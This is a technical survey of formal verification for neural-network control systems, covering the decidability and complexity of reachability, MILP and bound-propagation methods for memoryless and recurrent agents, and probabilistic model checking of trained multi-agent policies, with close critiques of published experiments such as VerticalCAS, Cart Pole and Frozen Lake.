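Even when the environment only copies the network's output into the next state, no algorithm can always decide whether the system reaches its target. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) proves this using a network with three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers. At each step, the network carries out one instruction of a two-counter machine, which stores a line number and two whole numbers. The machine can increase a counter, decrease it, or jump to another line if the counter is zero. The system reaches its target exactly when the machine halts, and no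 algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it halts.

Schilling and Zimmermann also prove that, for a broad class of environments, including many piecewise-linear ones, a search through depths 1, 2, 3 and so on will eventually find an unsafe state if one is reachable, but will never end if none is. Methods that check safety over unlimited time, including those for agents with memory, therefore cannot be both sound and complete in general.

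A time limit is also not enough for exact verification in every environment. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) studies aircraft that move in continuous time according to non-linear equations. It describes the safety problem for such systems as undecidable even over a finite time interval, and computes an over-approximation of the reachable states instead. The exact method of Akintunde and colleagues depends on both a time limit and piecewise-linear functions.

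### How hard the bounded problem is

Verifying bounded safety is coNP-complete. A violation always has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, and the problem is at least as hard as every other problem with this property. It is this hard even for one step, because checking one step includes checking a network on its own.

For the certificate, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) uses a list of which ReLUs are active and which are inactive, instead of the more obvious candidate, the input that leads to the violation. Once the list is known, the rest is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. The hard part is finding the right list. Each aircraft network below has 100 ReLUs, so evaluating one network per step for six steps involves 600 ReLUs and 2⁶⁰⁰ possible lists. Solvers can avoid trying most of them because the bounds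 often settle whether a ReLU is active.

Akintunde and colleagues prove that the verification problem for bounded CTL as a whole is in coNEXPTIME, the class for which certificates of failure may be exponentially long. This upper bound follows from the copies for "all successors", which can make the program exponentially large. They also prove a lower bound: the problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

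The proof of the lower bound uses logical statements such as "for every p there is a q such that exactly one of them is true". Deciding whether such statements are true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. The environment sets one variable to 0 or 1 at each step, and the network counts how many conditions the values satisfy. AX stands for "for every" and EX for "there is". The upper and lower bounds differ, so these proofs do not settle the exact complexity.

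### The aircraft experiment

Akintunde and colleagues tested the method on VerticalCAS, a system that advises a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches. They took it from *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019), which uses a simplified aircraft problem related to ACAS X, the next-generation collision-avoidance system.

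There is one neural agent, which consists of nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory. Each network reads three numbers: the other aircraft's relative altitude h, the pilot's own climb rate v, and the time τ until the aircraft are no longer horizontally separated. It gives each of nine advisories a score, and the agent issues the one with the highest score. The pilot then chooses an acceleration a, and after one second the state is

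h′ = h − v − a/2, v′ = v + a, τ′ = τ − 1.

The pilot's choice of acceleration is non-deterministic. After "do not descend", for example, a pilot whose climb rate does not yet comply may choose any acceleration between g/4 and g/3, where g is 32.2 feet per second squared. The experiment replaces this range with three values, g/4, 7g/24 and g/3. If the climb rate already complies, the acceleration is zero.

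At the start, the other aircraft is between 129 and 133 feet below, 25 seconds remain, and the pilot is descending at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 feet per second. The requirement AXᵏ(h > 100 ∨ h < −100) means the altitudes differ by more than 100 feet after exactly k steps.

The table gives running times in seconds for an initial climb rate of −19.5, where the requirement holds at every depth. The 2020 experiment had a two-hour limit, and the parallel method used eight processes on one desktop computer. The 2021 experiment used a slightly faster computer and an improved program.

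| Depth | Separate programs | Parallel, 2020 | One at a time, 2020 | Single program, 2020 | Parallel, 2021 | One at a time, 2021 | Single program, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 2.9 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 27 | 10.7 | 26.1 | 23.3 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 81 | 39.6 | 109.9 | over 2 hours | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 243 | 145.6 | 433.5 | over 2 hours | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
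| 6 | 729 | 797 | 2,174 | over 2 hours | 1.67 | 1.63 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 59,049 | not tested | not tested | not tested | 171.5 | 169.6 | 0.48 |

In 2020, the parallel method was the fastest from depth 2 onwards, but when a violation existed, solving the programs one at a time was often faster because the first program happened to contain a violation. At depth 6, the parallel method ran only 2.7 times as fast with eight processes as with one.

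### The counterexample at depth 3

With an initial climb rate of −22.5, the requirement fails at depth 3. In the counterexample, the other aircraft starts 129 feet below. The agent tells the pilot to climb at each step, and the pilot accelerates at g/4, or 8.05 feet per second squared. The formulas above give relative altitudes of −110.5, −100.1 and −97.7 feet after one, two and three seconds. The pilot is climbing by the end, but the earlier descent has already brought the two aircraft within 100 feet vertically.

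The outcome depends on how hard the pilot accelerates. If the same advisories allow an acceleration of g/3, a pilot who uses it is still about 110 feet above the other aircraft after three seconds. A simulation whose pilots all accelerate this hard could therefore miss the problem.

The experiment shows that the method can find a violation of the chosen altitude rule, but not that VerticalCAS allows collisions. A near mid-air collision also requires less than 500 feet of horizontal separation, and at the third step the aircraft still have 22 seconds before they lose horizontal separation.

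The rule also applies only at step k, not at earlier steps. With an initial climb rate of −28.5, the aircraft can be within 100 feet vertically at steps 2 to 5, yet the requirement holds at step 6. Proving bounded safety for six steps therefore requires checking the rule at each depth from 1 to 6.

### Three accelerations instead of a range

The proofs cover only a pilot who chooses one of the three accelerations at each step, so they do not cover an acceleration of 0.3g, although it lies within the permitted range for "do not descend".

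The next advisory depends on the altitude and climb rate, so an acceleration between the tested values can lead to a state where a network gives a different advisory, and testing the three values may not reveal this. If the advisories never changed, testing the two ends of the range would be enough, because more acceleration always means more altitude.

This gap is avoidable for a safety requirement. The program searches for a single bad path, so the acceleration could be a real-valued variable between g/4 and g/3. The equations for h′ and v′ would stay linear, and the program would need no switches for the three values. The compositional encoding does need the finite list, because it uses a separate program for each response. "All successors" also needs it, because it uses a copy for each response.

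Julian and Kochenderfer cover continuous ranges by dividing the state space into small cells and using a network verifier to find every action the network could choose in each cell. They then calculate a region that contains all possible next states under any disturbance up to a chosen size, and mark every cell this region touches as reachable. The method works for any type of network and for non-linear dynamics, but it is incomplete because it over-approximates the reachable states.

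Another test used a car that has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. This system has only two state variables, but the analysis used 341,523 cells. It proved that the car reaches the top from every starting state, even with disturbances of up to a quarter of the engine's full force. When 100 random samples per cell replaced the verifier, they missed an action in one cell, which would have been enough to invalidate the proof.

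### Feet per second or feet per minute?

Both versions of the paper by Akintunde and colleagues give the advisories in feet per second, such as "climb at least 1500 ft/s". They almost certainly mean feet per minute, the usual unit for climb rates in aviation. A climb of 1,500 feet per second would be faster than sound. A pilot accelerating at g/4 would need about three minutes to reach it, but the encounter begins with 25 seconds left. The same pilot would reach 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, in about six seconds.

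The counterexample at depth 3 is correct with either unit, because the climb rate is only 1.65 feet per second at the end and the pilot does not yet comply. At greater depths, the unit can change the result. A pilot accelerating at g/3 from −19.5 feet per second passes 25 feet per second after five steps and should then stop accelerating, but continues if the program compares the climb rate with 1,500 instead. It is unclear from the printed descriptions which value the program used.

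### What changed after 2020

The journal version reverses the ranking of the methods. At a climb rate of −19.5 and depth 6, the single program, which had run for two hours without a result, now takes 0.18 seconds. The new tool, VENMAS, calculates tighter bounds on the states and leaves out networks for advisories that cannot occur, so the solver has far fewer switches to decide. The compositional method also benefits, since it can discard many programs before solving them, but it still has to work through an exponential number of response sequences.

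Tight bounds are harder to get near the border between safe and unsafe starting states. With an initial climb rate of −39 and a depth of 9, the single program takes 228 seconds and the parallel method takes 98. With a climb rate of −43.5 and a depth of 10, all three methods exceed the new limit of one hour.

The journal version adds a *Frozen Lake* experiment on a three-by-three grid with two holes. The single program takes 3,476 seconds to prove that the agent avoids the holes for eight steps, compared with about 10 for either compositional method. The state has one variable per tile, which is 1 if the agent is there and 0 otherwise. After a slippery move from the centre, the agent may be on any of three tiles, so the single program has to let each of their variables range from 0 to 1. These bounds include impossible situations, such as the agent being on all three tiles at once. The compositional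 methods follow one outcome at a time, so each state they consider has the agent on exactly one tile.

The agent passes this safety test up to depth 10 but fails a second test, which also requires it to reach the goal at step k. The failure reveals little about the network, because the agent starts in a corner, where any move it chooses may slip towards one of the two outer edges. If moving into an edge leaves the agent in place, as in the standard game, the environment can keep any agent in the corner forever, so no policy could pass on all paths.

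VerticalCAS has since become a shared test problem. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) includes it among 12 benchmarks for four verification tools: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. An earlier round included VENMAS. The four current tools use over-approximations, so they can handle non-linear dynamics in continuous time but lack the completeness of the MILP method. As in the 2020 model, the pilot has only three possible accelerations after the advisory "clear of conflict", and the climb rates are in feet per second.

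## How can agents with memory be verified over unlimited time?

The exact method of Akintunde and colleagues requires agents without memory, but agents that observe only part of the state often need it. In the game *Lunar Lander*, the agent has to land a spacecraft between two flags. In the version tested below, it observes the craft's position and angle but not its speed. It can't tell from one observation whether the craft is drifting left or right, but it can if it remembers where the craft was a moment ago.

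Recurrent neural networks provide this memory. A recurrent layer reads the current observation oₜ together with its own previous output hₜ₋₁ and computes

hₜ = ReLU(W·oₜ + U·hₜ₋₁ + b),

where W, U and b contain learned weights. The vector hₜ is the agent's hidden state, so the verifier has to track the pair (x, h) instead of the environment's state x alone. Two recurrent layers of 32 units add 64 real numbers to the state. So do four agents with two layers of eight units each.

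Hosseini and colleagues describe one step of the whole system with a function e, which maps a pair (x, h) to every pair that may come next. As in the memoryless case, everything must be piecewise linear.

The first approach to verifying agents with memory was to remove the recurrence. *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues, 2019) replaces the recurrent network with an equivalent memoryless one that takes all observations so far as input and recomputes the earlier hidden states. If every action needs its own unrolled network, ten steps require 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 copies of the recurrent layers. *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) keeps each hidden state as a set of variables and reuses it at the next step, so ten copies are enough. This three-page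 abstract covers a single agent and reports no experiments. The 2025 paper extends the approach to teams and to all LTL formulas.

### Bounds through time

Hosseini and colleagues explain their method on a small recurrent network. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ can take any values between 0 and 1, and can change at every step. The network computes

y₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), zₜ = ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + zₜ₋₁), with z₀ = 0.

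The output z is also the memory. The verifier must show that z is at most 2 after two steps and after three steps.

Bound propagation through time takes less computation than the other technique. It uses the range of each variable at one step to compute the ranges at the next. Here y₁ lies between 0 and 1, and y₂ between 0 and 2, so y₁ − y₂ is at most 1 and z can rise by at most 1 per step. The upper bounds on z are therefore 1, 2 and 3 after one, two and three steps. These bounds prove that the requirement holds after two steps, but they don't show whether it holds after three.

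In fact, z stays at 0. The difference y₁ − y₂ is −2x₁ if x₂ ≥ x₁ and −(x₁ + x₂) otherwise, so it is never positive. The ranges allow a positive difference because they combine the largest y₁ with the smallest y₂, and no input produces both.

Linear bound propagation, which the method also allows, bounds each variable by a linear expression in the inputs instead of by a number. Replacing y₁ with its upper bound (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 shows that y₁ − y₂ is at most 1/2 − (3x₁ + x₂)/2, which is never above 1/2. Better bounds postpone the problem, but the error still accumulates. The bound on z now rises by 0.5 per step, so the proof works up to step 4 and fails at step 5.

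The final test in the printed algorithm needs correcting before anyone uses it for teams. It checks the requirement only at the point where every variable has its smallest possible value and the point where every variable has its largest. Suppose two robots have positions p₁ and p₂ between 0 and 1, and the requirement is p₁ − p₂ ≤ 0.5. The difference is 0 at both points, so the test passes, yet p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0 violate the requirement. A sound test of such a requirement uses the upper bound of each variable with a positive coefficient and the lower bound of each variable with a negative one.

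### The exact encoding

The second technique, recursive MILP, keeps the relations between variables. It builds the program for step t by adding one more copy of the constraints for e to the program for step t − 1, using the big-M encoding from the previous section for the ReLUs. The program therefore grows linearly with the number of steps. For the small network, the solver finds that the largest possible z₃ is 0, which proves the requirement after three steps as well as after two.

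Each ReLU still adds a switch, and adaptive splitting uses the quickly computed bounds to set some of these switches in advance. In the small network, x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so y₂ is simply x₁ + x₂ and needs no switch. The sign of x₂ − x₁ can vary, so y₁ still needs its switch. The full procedure tries the bounds alone first and uses the MILP with adaptive splitting only if they are inconclusive.

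Hosseini and colleagues prove that this approach can decide every bounded LTL formula. They break a formula down into linear inequalities about single steps and describe how to check one such inequality. That description is not enough for formulas with "or". If the wind always blows a robot either left or right, "left or right" holds on every path, but neither "left" nor "right" does, so checking them separately would wrongly reject the formula. The result still holds because a single program can search for a path that violates the whole formula.

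The *Lunar Lander* experiment tested the methods' speed. The agent has two recurrent layers of 32 units, and wind makes the environment non-deterministic. The requirement is that the craft's angle is smaller than ε after exactly t steps. The table gives times in seconds for ε = π/20, or 9 degrees. A dash means the method exceeded the 10,000-second limit.

| Step t | Unrolling (2019) | Recursive MILP (2023) | With bounds and splitting (2025) | Gain over 2023 |
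|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 210.5 | 13.5 | 0.1 | about 135 times |
| 3 | 437.1 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 1.9 times |
| 5 | 7,972.0 | 80.4 | 49.6 | 1.6 times |
| 8 | – | 393.9 | 287.4 | 1.4 times |
| 9 | – | 946.8 | 475.7 | 2.0 times |
| 10 | – | 2,241.2 | 553.3 | 4.1 times |

Hosseini and colleagues measured a gain over the 2023 method of between 3.5 and 4.1 times at step 10 for the three angles they tested, and of less than 2 times at steps 4 to 8. These gains are smaller than the order of magnitude or so that they claim at larger time steps. Gains of ten times or more occur only in the first steps, where the bounds determine the result without the solver. The gain over unrolling is much larger, about 160 times at step 5.

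The column headings for the angles appear to be in reverse order. At step 3, the bounds alone settle the column headed π/30 (6 degrees), while the columns headed π/20 (9 degrees) and π/10 (18 degrees) need the solver. But bounds can prove a requirement and cannot refute it, and if they prove that the angle is below 6 degrees, they also prove that it is below 9 and 18. With the headings reversed, the bounds alone would settle only the loosest requirement, as expected. The middle column, used in the table above, is the same either way.

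### Three ways past the time limit

None of this covers requirements with "always" or "eventually" and no deadline. Hosseini and colleagues use three techniques for such requirements, taken from the verification of ordinary software and hardware. "Yes" in the table means the technique works for some systems and returns "unknown" for others.

| Technique | Prove "always" | Refute "always" | Prove "eventually" | Refute "eventually" |
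|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded paths | no | yes | yes | no |
| Lassos | no | no | no | yes |
| Inductive invariants | yes | no | no | yes |

The simplest method is to check only the first k steps of each path. If any path reaches an unsafe state in those steps, "always safe" is false, and if every path reaches the goal in those steps, "eventually reach the goal" is true. Proving "eventually" this way requires a single k that works for all paths, and there may not be one. Suppose a robot starts at any position above 0 and up to 1, and doubles its position at every step. It always reaches or passes 1, but this can take arbitrarily many steps if it starts close to 0, so no k works for every starting position.

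Hosseini and colleagues prove that no algorithm can verify every agent with memory over unlimited time. Their proof uses a single agent in an environment that copies the agent's action into the next state. Recurrent networks can simulate any Turing machine, so no algorithm can always decide whether one of the agent's outputs will eventually exceed a given threshold.

They also reject Akintunde and colleagues' earlier undecidability proof for memoryless agents, arguing that a continuous ReLU network cannot round every number correctly. But that proof needs correct rounding only in separate ranges, so it still stands.

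### Lassos

A verifier can refute "eventually reach the goal" by finding a lasso (a path that ends in a loop) that never reaches the goal. For agents with memory, the loop must return to the same hidden state as well as the same environment state. The search needs the exact encoding, since an over-approximation could contain loops that the real system cannot follow.

The lasso algorithm printed in the paper is wrong because it can report a lasso when no path repeats a state. For each step t, it collects the states that some path can be in without having reached the goal, and it reports a lasso when the sets for two different steps overlap. Suppose a robot starts in cell 1 or cell 2 of a corridor and moves one cell to the right at each step until it reaches the goal, cell 3. Cell 2 is possible at both step 0 and step 1, so the algorithm reports a lasso, even though both paths reach the goal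 within two steps and neither visits a cell twice. The paper's text defines a lasso correctly, as a single path that has equal states at two steps. Adding this definition to the program as a constraint removes the error.

Even a correct search can miss failures. For example, a robot that halves its distance to a target at every step never arrives, but it also never repeats a state, so its path contains no lasso.

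A genuine lasso refutes the claim that something eventually happens on all paths, but it may not refute the claim that it eventually happens with probability one. At the junction without collisions, the path where the robots stay blocked forever is a lasso, but the robots pass with probability one.

More generally, let q be the probability that a system completes one round of the loop. If the distribution of the next state depends only on the current state and the joint action, q is the same in every round because the hidden states are the same, so the system follows the loop for m rounds with probability qᵐ. If q is below 1, the system stays in the loop forever with probability zero, and whether it almost surely reaches the goal depends on where it goes after leaving the loop. If q is 1 and the system enters the loop with positive probability, the lasso also refutes the probabilistic requirement.

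The second condition matters when the initial state is continuous. A pendulum that hangs exactly straight down may stay there forever if its agent applies no force in that position. This is a lasso with no exit, but a pendulum whose starting angle is drawn from a continuous distribution has zero probability of starting there.

### Inductive invariants

Proving that a system is always safe requires an argument that covers infinitely many steps, which an inductive invariant provides. Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, define it as a set of safe states that contains every initial state and that no step can leave. The system therefore stays in the set, and so remains safe, at every step.

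The set of all safe states is often not an inductive invariant, even if the system is safe. Suppose a robot with position x and a one-number memory h moves by h at each step and then changes the sign of h. It is safe as long as x is at most 1. If it starts with x = 0 and h = 1, its position alternates between 0 and 1, so it is always safe. But the set of safe states also includes x = 1, h = 1, which leads to x = 2. The robot never reaches that state, because h is always −1 when x = 1. The proof works only if the invariant also restricts the memory, for example by allowing only the pairs (x, h) = (0, 1) and (1, −1).

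Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, object that verifiers using coarse ranges for hidden states allow histories that cannot occur. Their method samples hidden states instead, which gives estimates rather than proofs.

Hosseini and colleagues search for invariants in two ways. The "minimal" search starts with the initial states and adds the states that are possible after one step, two steps and so on, until a step adds nothing new, which gives exactly the set of reachable states. The "maximal" search starts with all possible combinations of environment state and hidden state, applies e to them repeatedly, and stops when every remaining state is safe. The states reached from the real initial states in the steps before that must also be safe.

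The two searches behave differently on the halving robot. Suppose its position can be anywhere from −8 to 8, its target is at 0, and it must always stay within 1 of the target. If it starts at exactly 1, the minimal search keeps adding new positions (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ...) and never finishes. The maximal search shrinks the range to [−4, 4], [−2, 2] and [−1, 1], and succeeds after three steps. A larger set of initial states can make the proof easier. If the robot may start anywhere between 0 and 1, the minimal search succeeds after one step, because every new position is already in that set.

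To confirm that no new states have appeared in the minimal search, the verifier must show that every path of length t ends in a state that some shorter path also ends in. This is harder than searching for one bad path, and the paper doesn't explain how an ordinary MILP solver does it.

The 2023 algorithm for "always" was less precise. Hosseini and Lomuscio compute the set of all actions the agent might ever take, then check that each of those actions leads from every safe state to a safe state. This loses the connection between a state and the action the agent takes there. In an example from Zhou and Tripakis, a counter runs through 0, 1, 2, 3 and back to 0, and a network chooses at each step whether to add one or reset. The network resets at 3, so the counter never exceeds 3. But a check that ignores the connection combines 3 with "add one", gets 4, and fails.

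Zhou and Tripakis check a proposed invariant by dividing it into pieces. For each piece, a network verifier computes a range that contains all the network's outputs, and a second solver checks that these outputs lead back into the invariant whatever the environment does. If the check is inconclusive, the algorithm splits the piece and tries again. In their experiments, this took seconds for networks with two layers of 1,024 neurons, while a single combined check took over an hour for every network larger than two layers of 56. Their networks have no memory, and someone has to propose the invariant first. In principle, a recurrent network's hidden state could be treated as part of the environment's state, but the algorithm would then have to split a space with dozens of extra dimensions.

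Invariants can also disprove a claim that an agent eventually reaches a target. For the halving robot that starts at 1, the positions above 0 and up to 1 form an inductive invariant that excludes the target, so the robot never reaches it. In stochastic systems, functions called supermartingales serve a similar purpose, but they give a bound on probability instead of certainty.

### Cart Pole and Pendulum

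Hosseini and colleagues tested requirements that have no deadline on two single-agent problems. The real equations of motion are non-linear, so the verifier used piecewise-linear approximations, and the results apply to those approximations.

In *Cart Pole*, the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. The cart starts at the centre with the pole upright. The pole's angle must never exceed ε, and the cart must always stay within 1 unit of the centre. The table shows the running time and the depth at which the search stopped, up to a maximum of 9.

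| Recurrent network | ε = π/40 (4.5°) | ε = π/30 (6°) | ε = π/20 (9°) | ε = π/10 (18°) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of 16 | 2.7 s, depth 2 | 2.3 s, depth 1 | 2.0 s, depth 1 | 2.3 s, depth 1 |
| One layer of 32 | 41.3 s, depth 3, minimal invariant | timeout, depth 9 | 7,571.2 s, depth 8 | timeout, depth 9 |
| Two layers of 16 | 9.8 s, depth 1, maximal invariant | 5.3 s, depth 1, maximal invariant | 9.3 s, depth 1, maximal invariant | 11.7 s, depth 2, minimal invariant |

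According to the paper, the first network fails every version of the requirement, the second is hard to verify, and the third is guaranteed to keep the pole balanced indefinitely. The printed figures do not support that guarantee, which would be the paper's strongest result.

The second row contradicts itself. For π/40 the search found an invariant, so the requirement holds. For π/20 it found no invariant and stopped before the maximum depth, which the algorithm does only when it finds a violation. But if the pole never leans more than π/40 (4.5 degrees), it can't lean more than π/20 (9 degrees). Reversing the column headings, as for *Lunar Lander*, removes this contradiction and makes the depths in the first and third rows plausible, but it doesn't explain the rest of the second row. A minimal invariant contains exactly the reachable states, whatever the angle in the requirement, so if there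 is one at depth 3, the search should have reached a result for all four angles by that depth.

The maximal invariants in the third row are a bigger problem, because they would mean that the cart is within 1 unit of the centre almost immediately, whatever state it starts from. The paper allows positions up to 4.8 units away, and a stationary cart 4 units from the centre cannot cover 3 units in one step. The implementation may have used a smaller state space than the paper describes. The formula also mistakenly limits the angle only from above, so as written it would allow the pole to fall to the other side.

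In *Pendulum*, the agent has to swing a pendulum upright from an uncertain starting position. The free end must eventually reach a height of at least 1 − ε, where 1 is the top. The verifier searched for lassos and for proofs with bounded paths, up to a depth of 20. The bounds alone settled none of the cases.

| Recurrent network | ε = 0.15 | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of 10 | 60 s, step 15 | 32 s, step 13 | 86 s, step 19 | 183 s, step 20 |
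| One layer of 20 | 2,156 s, step 19 | 6,903 s, step 20 | 5,314 s, step 20 | 6,012 s, step 20 |
| Two layers of 10 | 8,626 s, step 18 | timeout, step 20 | timeout, step 20 | timeout, step 20 |

Hosseini and colleagues conclude that the smallest network performs worst, but the steps in its row are hard to explain. A lasso that stays below a height of 0.85 also stays below 0.90, so a stricter target should never delay a refutation. A proof for the stricter target also proves the looser one, so it should never make a proof come sooner. If each search went one step at a time and stopped at the first answer, no combination of proofs and refutations fits the sequence 15, 13, 19. The error in the lasso algorithm adds to the doubt. The pendulum can start in many positions, so two different paths may pass through the same state at different times, and the printed algorithm would count this as a failure.

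### Two and four agents

The only multi-agent test is *Simple Spread*, with two or four agents that each have two recurrent layers of eight units. The agents start anywhere in a square with sides of length 2. Let "near" mean that the first agent is within 0.1 of a landmark, counting horizontal plus vertical distance. For values of t up to 9, Hosseini and colleagues checked two formulas:

- ξₜ = □≤t ◇≤t near
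- χₜ = ◇≤t □≤t near.

The first means that from each step up to t, the agent is near a landmark within the next t steps. The second means that at some step up to t, the agent is near a landmark and stays near one for the next t steps. Both can depend on what happens up to step 2t, so t = 9 involves 18 steps. The running times grow almost exponentially with t.

The paper reports that χₜ holds for both teams and ξₜ fails, which is impossible for the formulas as printed. If χₜ holds, the agent stays near a landmark from some step i ≤ t until step i + t, and this period always includes step t. Step t is also within the next t steps from every starting point that ξₜ considers, so an agent that satisfies χₜ also satisfies ξₜ.

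The labels are probably swapped. The text first introduces the requirement to reach a landmark and remain there, then the requirement to keep reaching landmarks, but the formulas appear in the opposite order. If the text is right, the verifier proved that the first agent keeps getting near a landmark and found a path on which it does not stay there.

Neither formula includes collisions or the positions of the other agents, so the test does not check whether the team covers all the landmarks safely. Both formulas have a time limit. The method can handle both teams of agents with memory and requirements with no time limit, but no experiment in the paper combines them.

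## How are trained multi-agent policies checked in a finite stochastic model?

If an environment has finitely many states and the verifier knows its transition probabilities, the verifier can run each network on every observation that can occur and record its output, without analysing the network's weights. The result is a Markov chain. The verifier passes it to a probabilistic model checker, usually PRISM or Storm, which calculates the probabilities of temporal properties.

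### Building the chain

*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that does this for one agent. The user describes the environment as an MDP in PRISM's modelling language. Starting from the initial state, the tool runs the network to get an action, looks up the possible next states under that action, and adds them to the chain with their probabilities. It repeats this for each new state until no new ones appear, so the chain leaves out states that the policy never reaches.

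*Model Checking for Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Reactive Defense Methods* (Gross, Schmidl and colleagues, 2023) extends COOL-MC to teams of agents. At each state, a wrapper computes every agent's observation, runs every network, and combines the actions into one joint action, so COOL-MC can treat the team as a single agent. If the policies are stochastic, the formula in the first section gives the Markov chain's transition probabilities.

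This procedure only evaluates the networks, so it works for any architecture. A larger network only makes each evaluation slower, whereas in the MILP methods each additional ReLU can double the number of cases. However, this procedure requires the verifier to list every reachable state, which is impossible when states are continuous.

### Two agents at a junction

Suppose two agents wait at a junction. At each step, agent 1 enters with probability 0.1 and agent 2, independently, with probability 0.2. If both enter, they collide. If only one enters, the encounter ends safely, and if neither does, they face the same situation again. The probabilities for one step are

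- both enter: 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02
- exactly one enters: 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26
- neither enters: 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

The probability q of ever colliding therefore satisfies q = 0.02 + 0.72q, which gives q = 0.02/0.28, or about 7.1 per cent.

Larger chains have one such equation for each state. Once the model checker has found the states where the probability p(x) of ever reaching a bad state is 0 or 1, the equation for every other state x is

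p(x) = Σₓ′ P(x′ | x) · p(x′).

A model checker could solve these equations by elimination, as we just did, but for millions of states it usually iterates. It starts with 0 for every state that is not bad and repeatedly substitutes the current values into the right-hand sides. At the junction, this gives 0.02, 0.034, 0.045 and so on. After ten rounds the value is 0.069, below the correct 0.0714.

The rule for stopping affects soundness. A common rule is to stop once the values change by less than a threshold such as 10⁻⁶. If the agents stay at the junction with probability r per step, the remaining error is r/(1 − r) times the last change. This factor is about 2.6 for r = 0.72, which is harmless. For r = 0.9999 the factor is about 10,000, so the result could be too low by 0.01, and the model checker might report a false bound as proved. A safer method also runs a second sequence that starts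 at 1 and approaches the answer from above (1, 0.74, 0.553, …). The true value always lies between the two sequences, and at the junction they are within 10⁻⁶ of each other after 43 rounds. PRISM and Storm both offer methods of this kind.

The product 0.1 × 0.2 is correct only if the agents randomise independently. Kwiatkowska and colleagues also describe agents that coordinate through a public signal, such as a shared coin toss. If agents following the signal never enter at the same time, each could enter as often as before without risk of collision. A verifier that multiplied their individual probabilities would still report 7.1 per cent.

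### Replacing random choices with the most likely action

Gross and colleagues (2023) handle random policies by always taking the most probable action, as does Gross (2025) in *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking*. This keeps the chain small, but it can change the answer completely.

At the junction, waiting is the most likely action for both agents. Under the rule they wait forever, so the collision probability falls from 7.1 per cent to 0, and the probability that the encounter ever ends falls from 1 to 0. A verifier that checked only for collisions would report that the team is safe and miss that the modified agents never move. The rule can also make a team look more dangerous than it is, as the last row of the table shows.

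| Probability of entering (agent 1, agent 2) | Collision probability, random choice | Collision probability, most likely action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2 | 7.1% | 0% |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 31.6% | 0% |
| 0.6, 0.6 | 42.9% | 100% |

The results are correct for agents that also take their most likely action when deployed, as many do. For agents that sample their actions, the chain needs the policy's action probabilities. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) presents a method for such policies that works with any learning algorithm, provided the next state depends only on the current state and action.

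Keeping the policies' action probabilities makes the Markov chain larger. Networks with stochastic policies usually give every action a nonzero probability, so the chain includes every state reachable in the full MDP. Leaving out states that the policies can't reach then doesn't reduce the number of states.

### A trained network on slippery ice

One of the COOL-MC experiments is small enough to check by hand. Gross and colleagues trained a network on *Frozen Lake* and calculated a 0.18 probability that the agent ever falls into the water. They also report that the agent can fall in from only one cell, where the network moves left. This is the cell from the first section with holes on both sides.

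Number the cells 0 to 15, row by row, so that this is cell 6 and the goal is cell 15. The network moves down in cell 9. For the other cells, assume that it moves left in cell 10, right in cell 13 and down in cell 14, and that it avoids all risk along the top and left edges. From those edges, the agent then always ends up in cell 9. If fᵢ is the probability of ever falling in from cell i, the equations are

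- f₆ = (1 + f₉ + f₁₀)/3
- f₉ = (f₁₃ + f₉ + f₁₀)/3
- f₁₀ = (f₉ + f₆ + f₁₄)/3
- f₁₃ = (f₁₄ + f₉ + f₁₃)/3
- f₁₄ = (0 + f₁₃ + f₁₄)/3.

In the first equation, for example, the agent slips into the hole, up to the top edge or down to cell 10, each with probability 1/3. The solution is f₉ = 3/17, or 0.176, which matches the published 0.18 because the agent always gets from the start to cell 9. The probability of reaching the goal from cell 10 is 13/17, or 0.76, as Gross and colleagues report. No other choice of action in any cell would lower the risk of falling into the hole, so the network has learned the best possible policy for this map. More training could not reduce the remaining 18 per cent risk, which comes from the ice.

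### How the state space grows

The table shows how much smaller the chain is than the full MDP in three single-agent COOL-MC environments. In Taxi, the agent must transport passengers without running out of fuel. In Collision Avoidance, it must avoid two obstacles on a grid.

| Environment | States in MDP | States in chain | Transitions in MDP | Transitions in chain | Building time | Checking time |
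|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 17 | 14 | 152 | 34 | 0.25 s | 0 s |
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | 39,608 | 507 | about 5 s | 0 s |
| Collision, 10 × 10 | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 118,595,768 | 29,256,683 | 3,106 s | 226 s |
| Collision, 11 × 11 | 1,885,813 | 1,771,561 | 211,956,692 | 52,433,826 | 3,909 s | 314 s |
| Collision, 12 × 12 | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | 359,797,152 | 89,198,366 | 6,619 s | failed |

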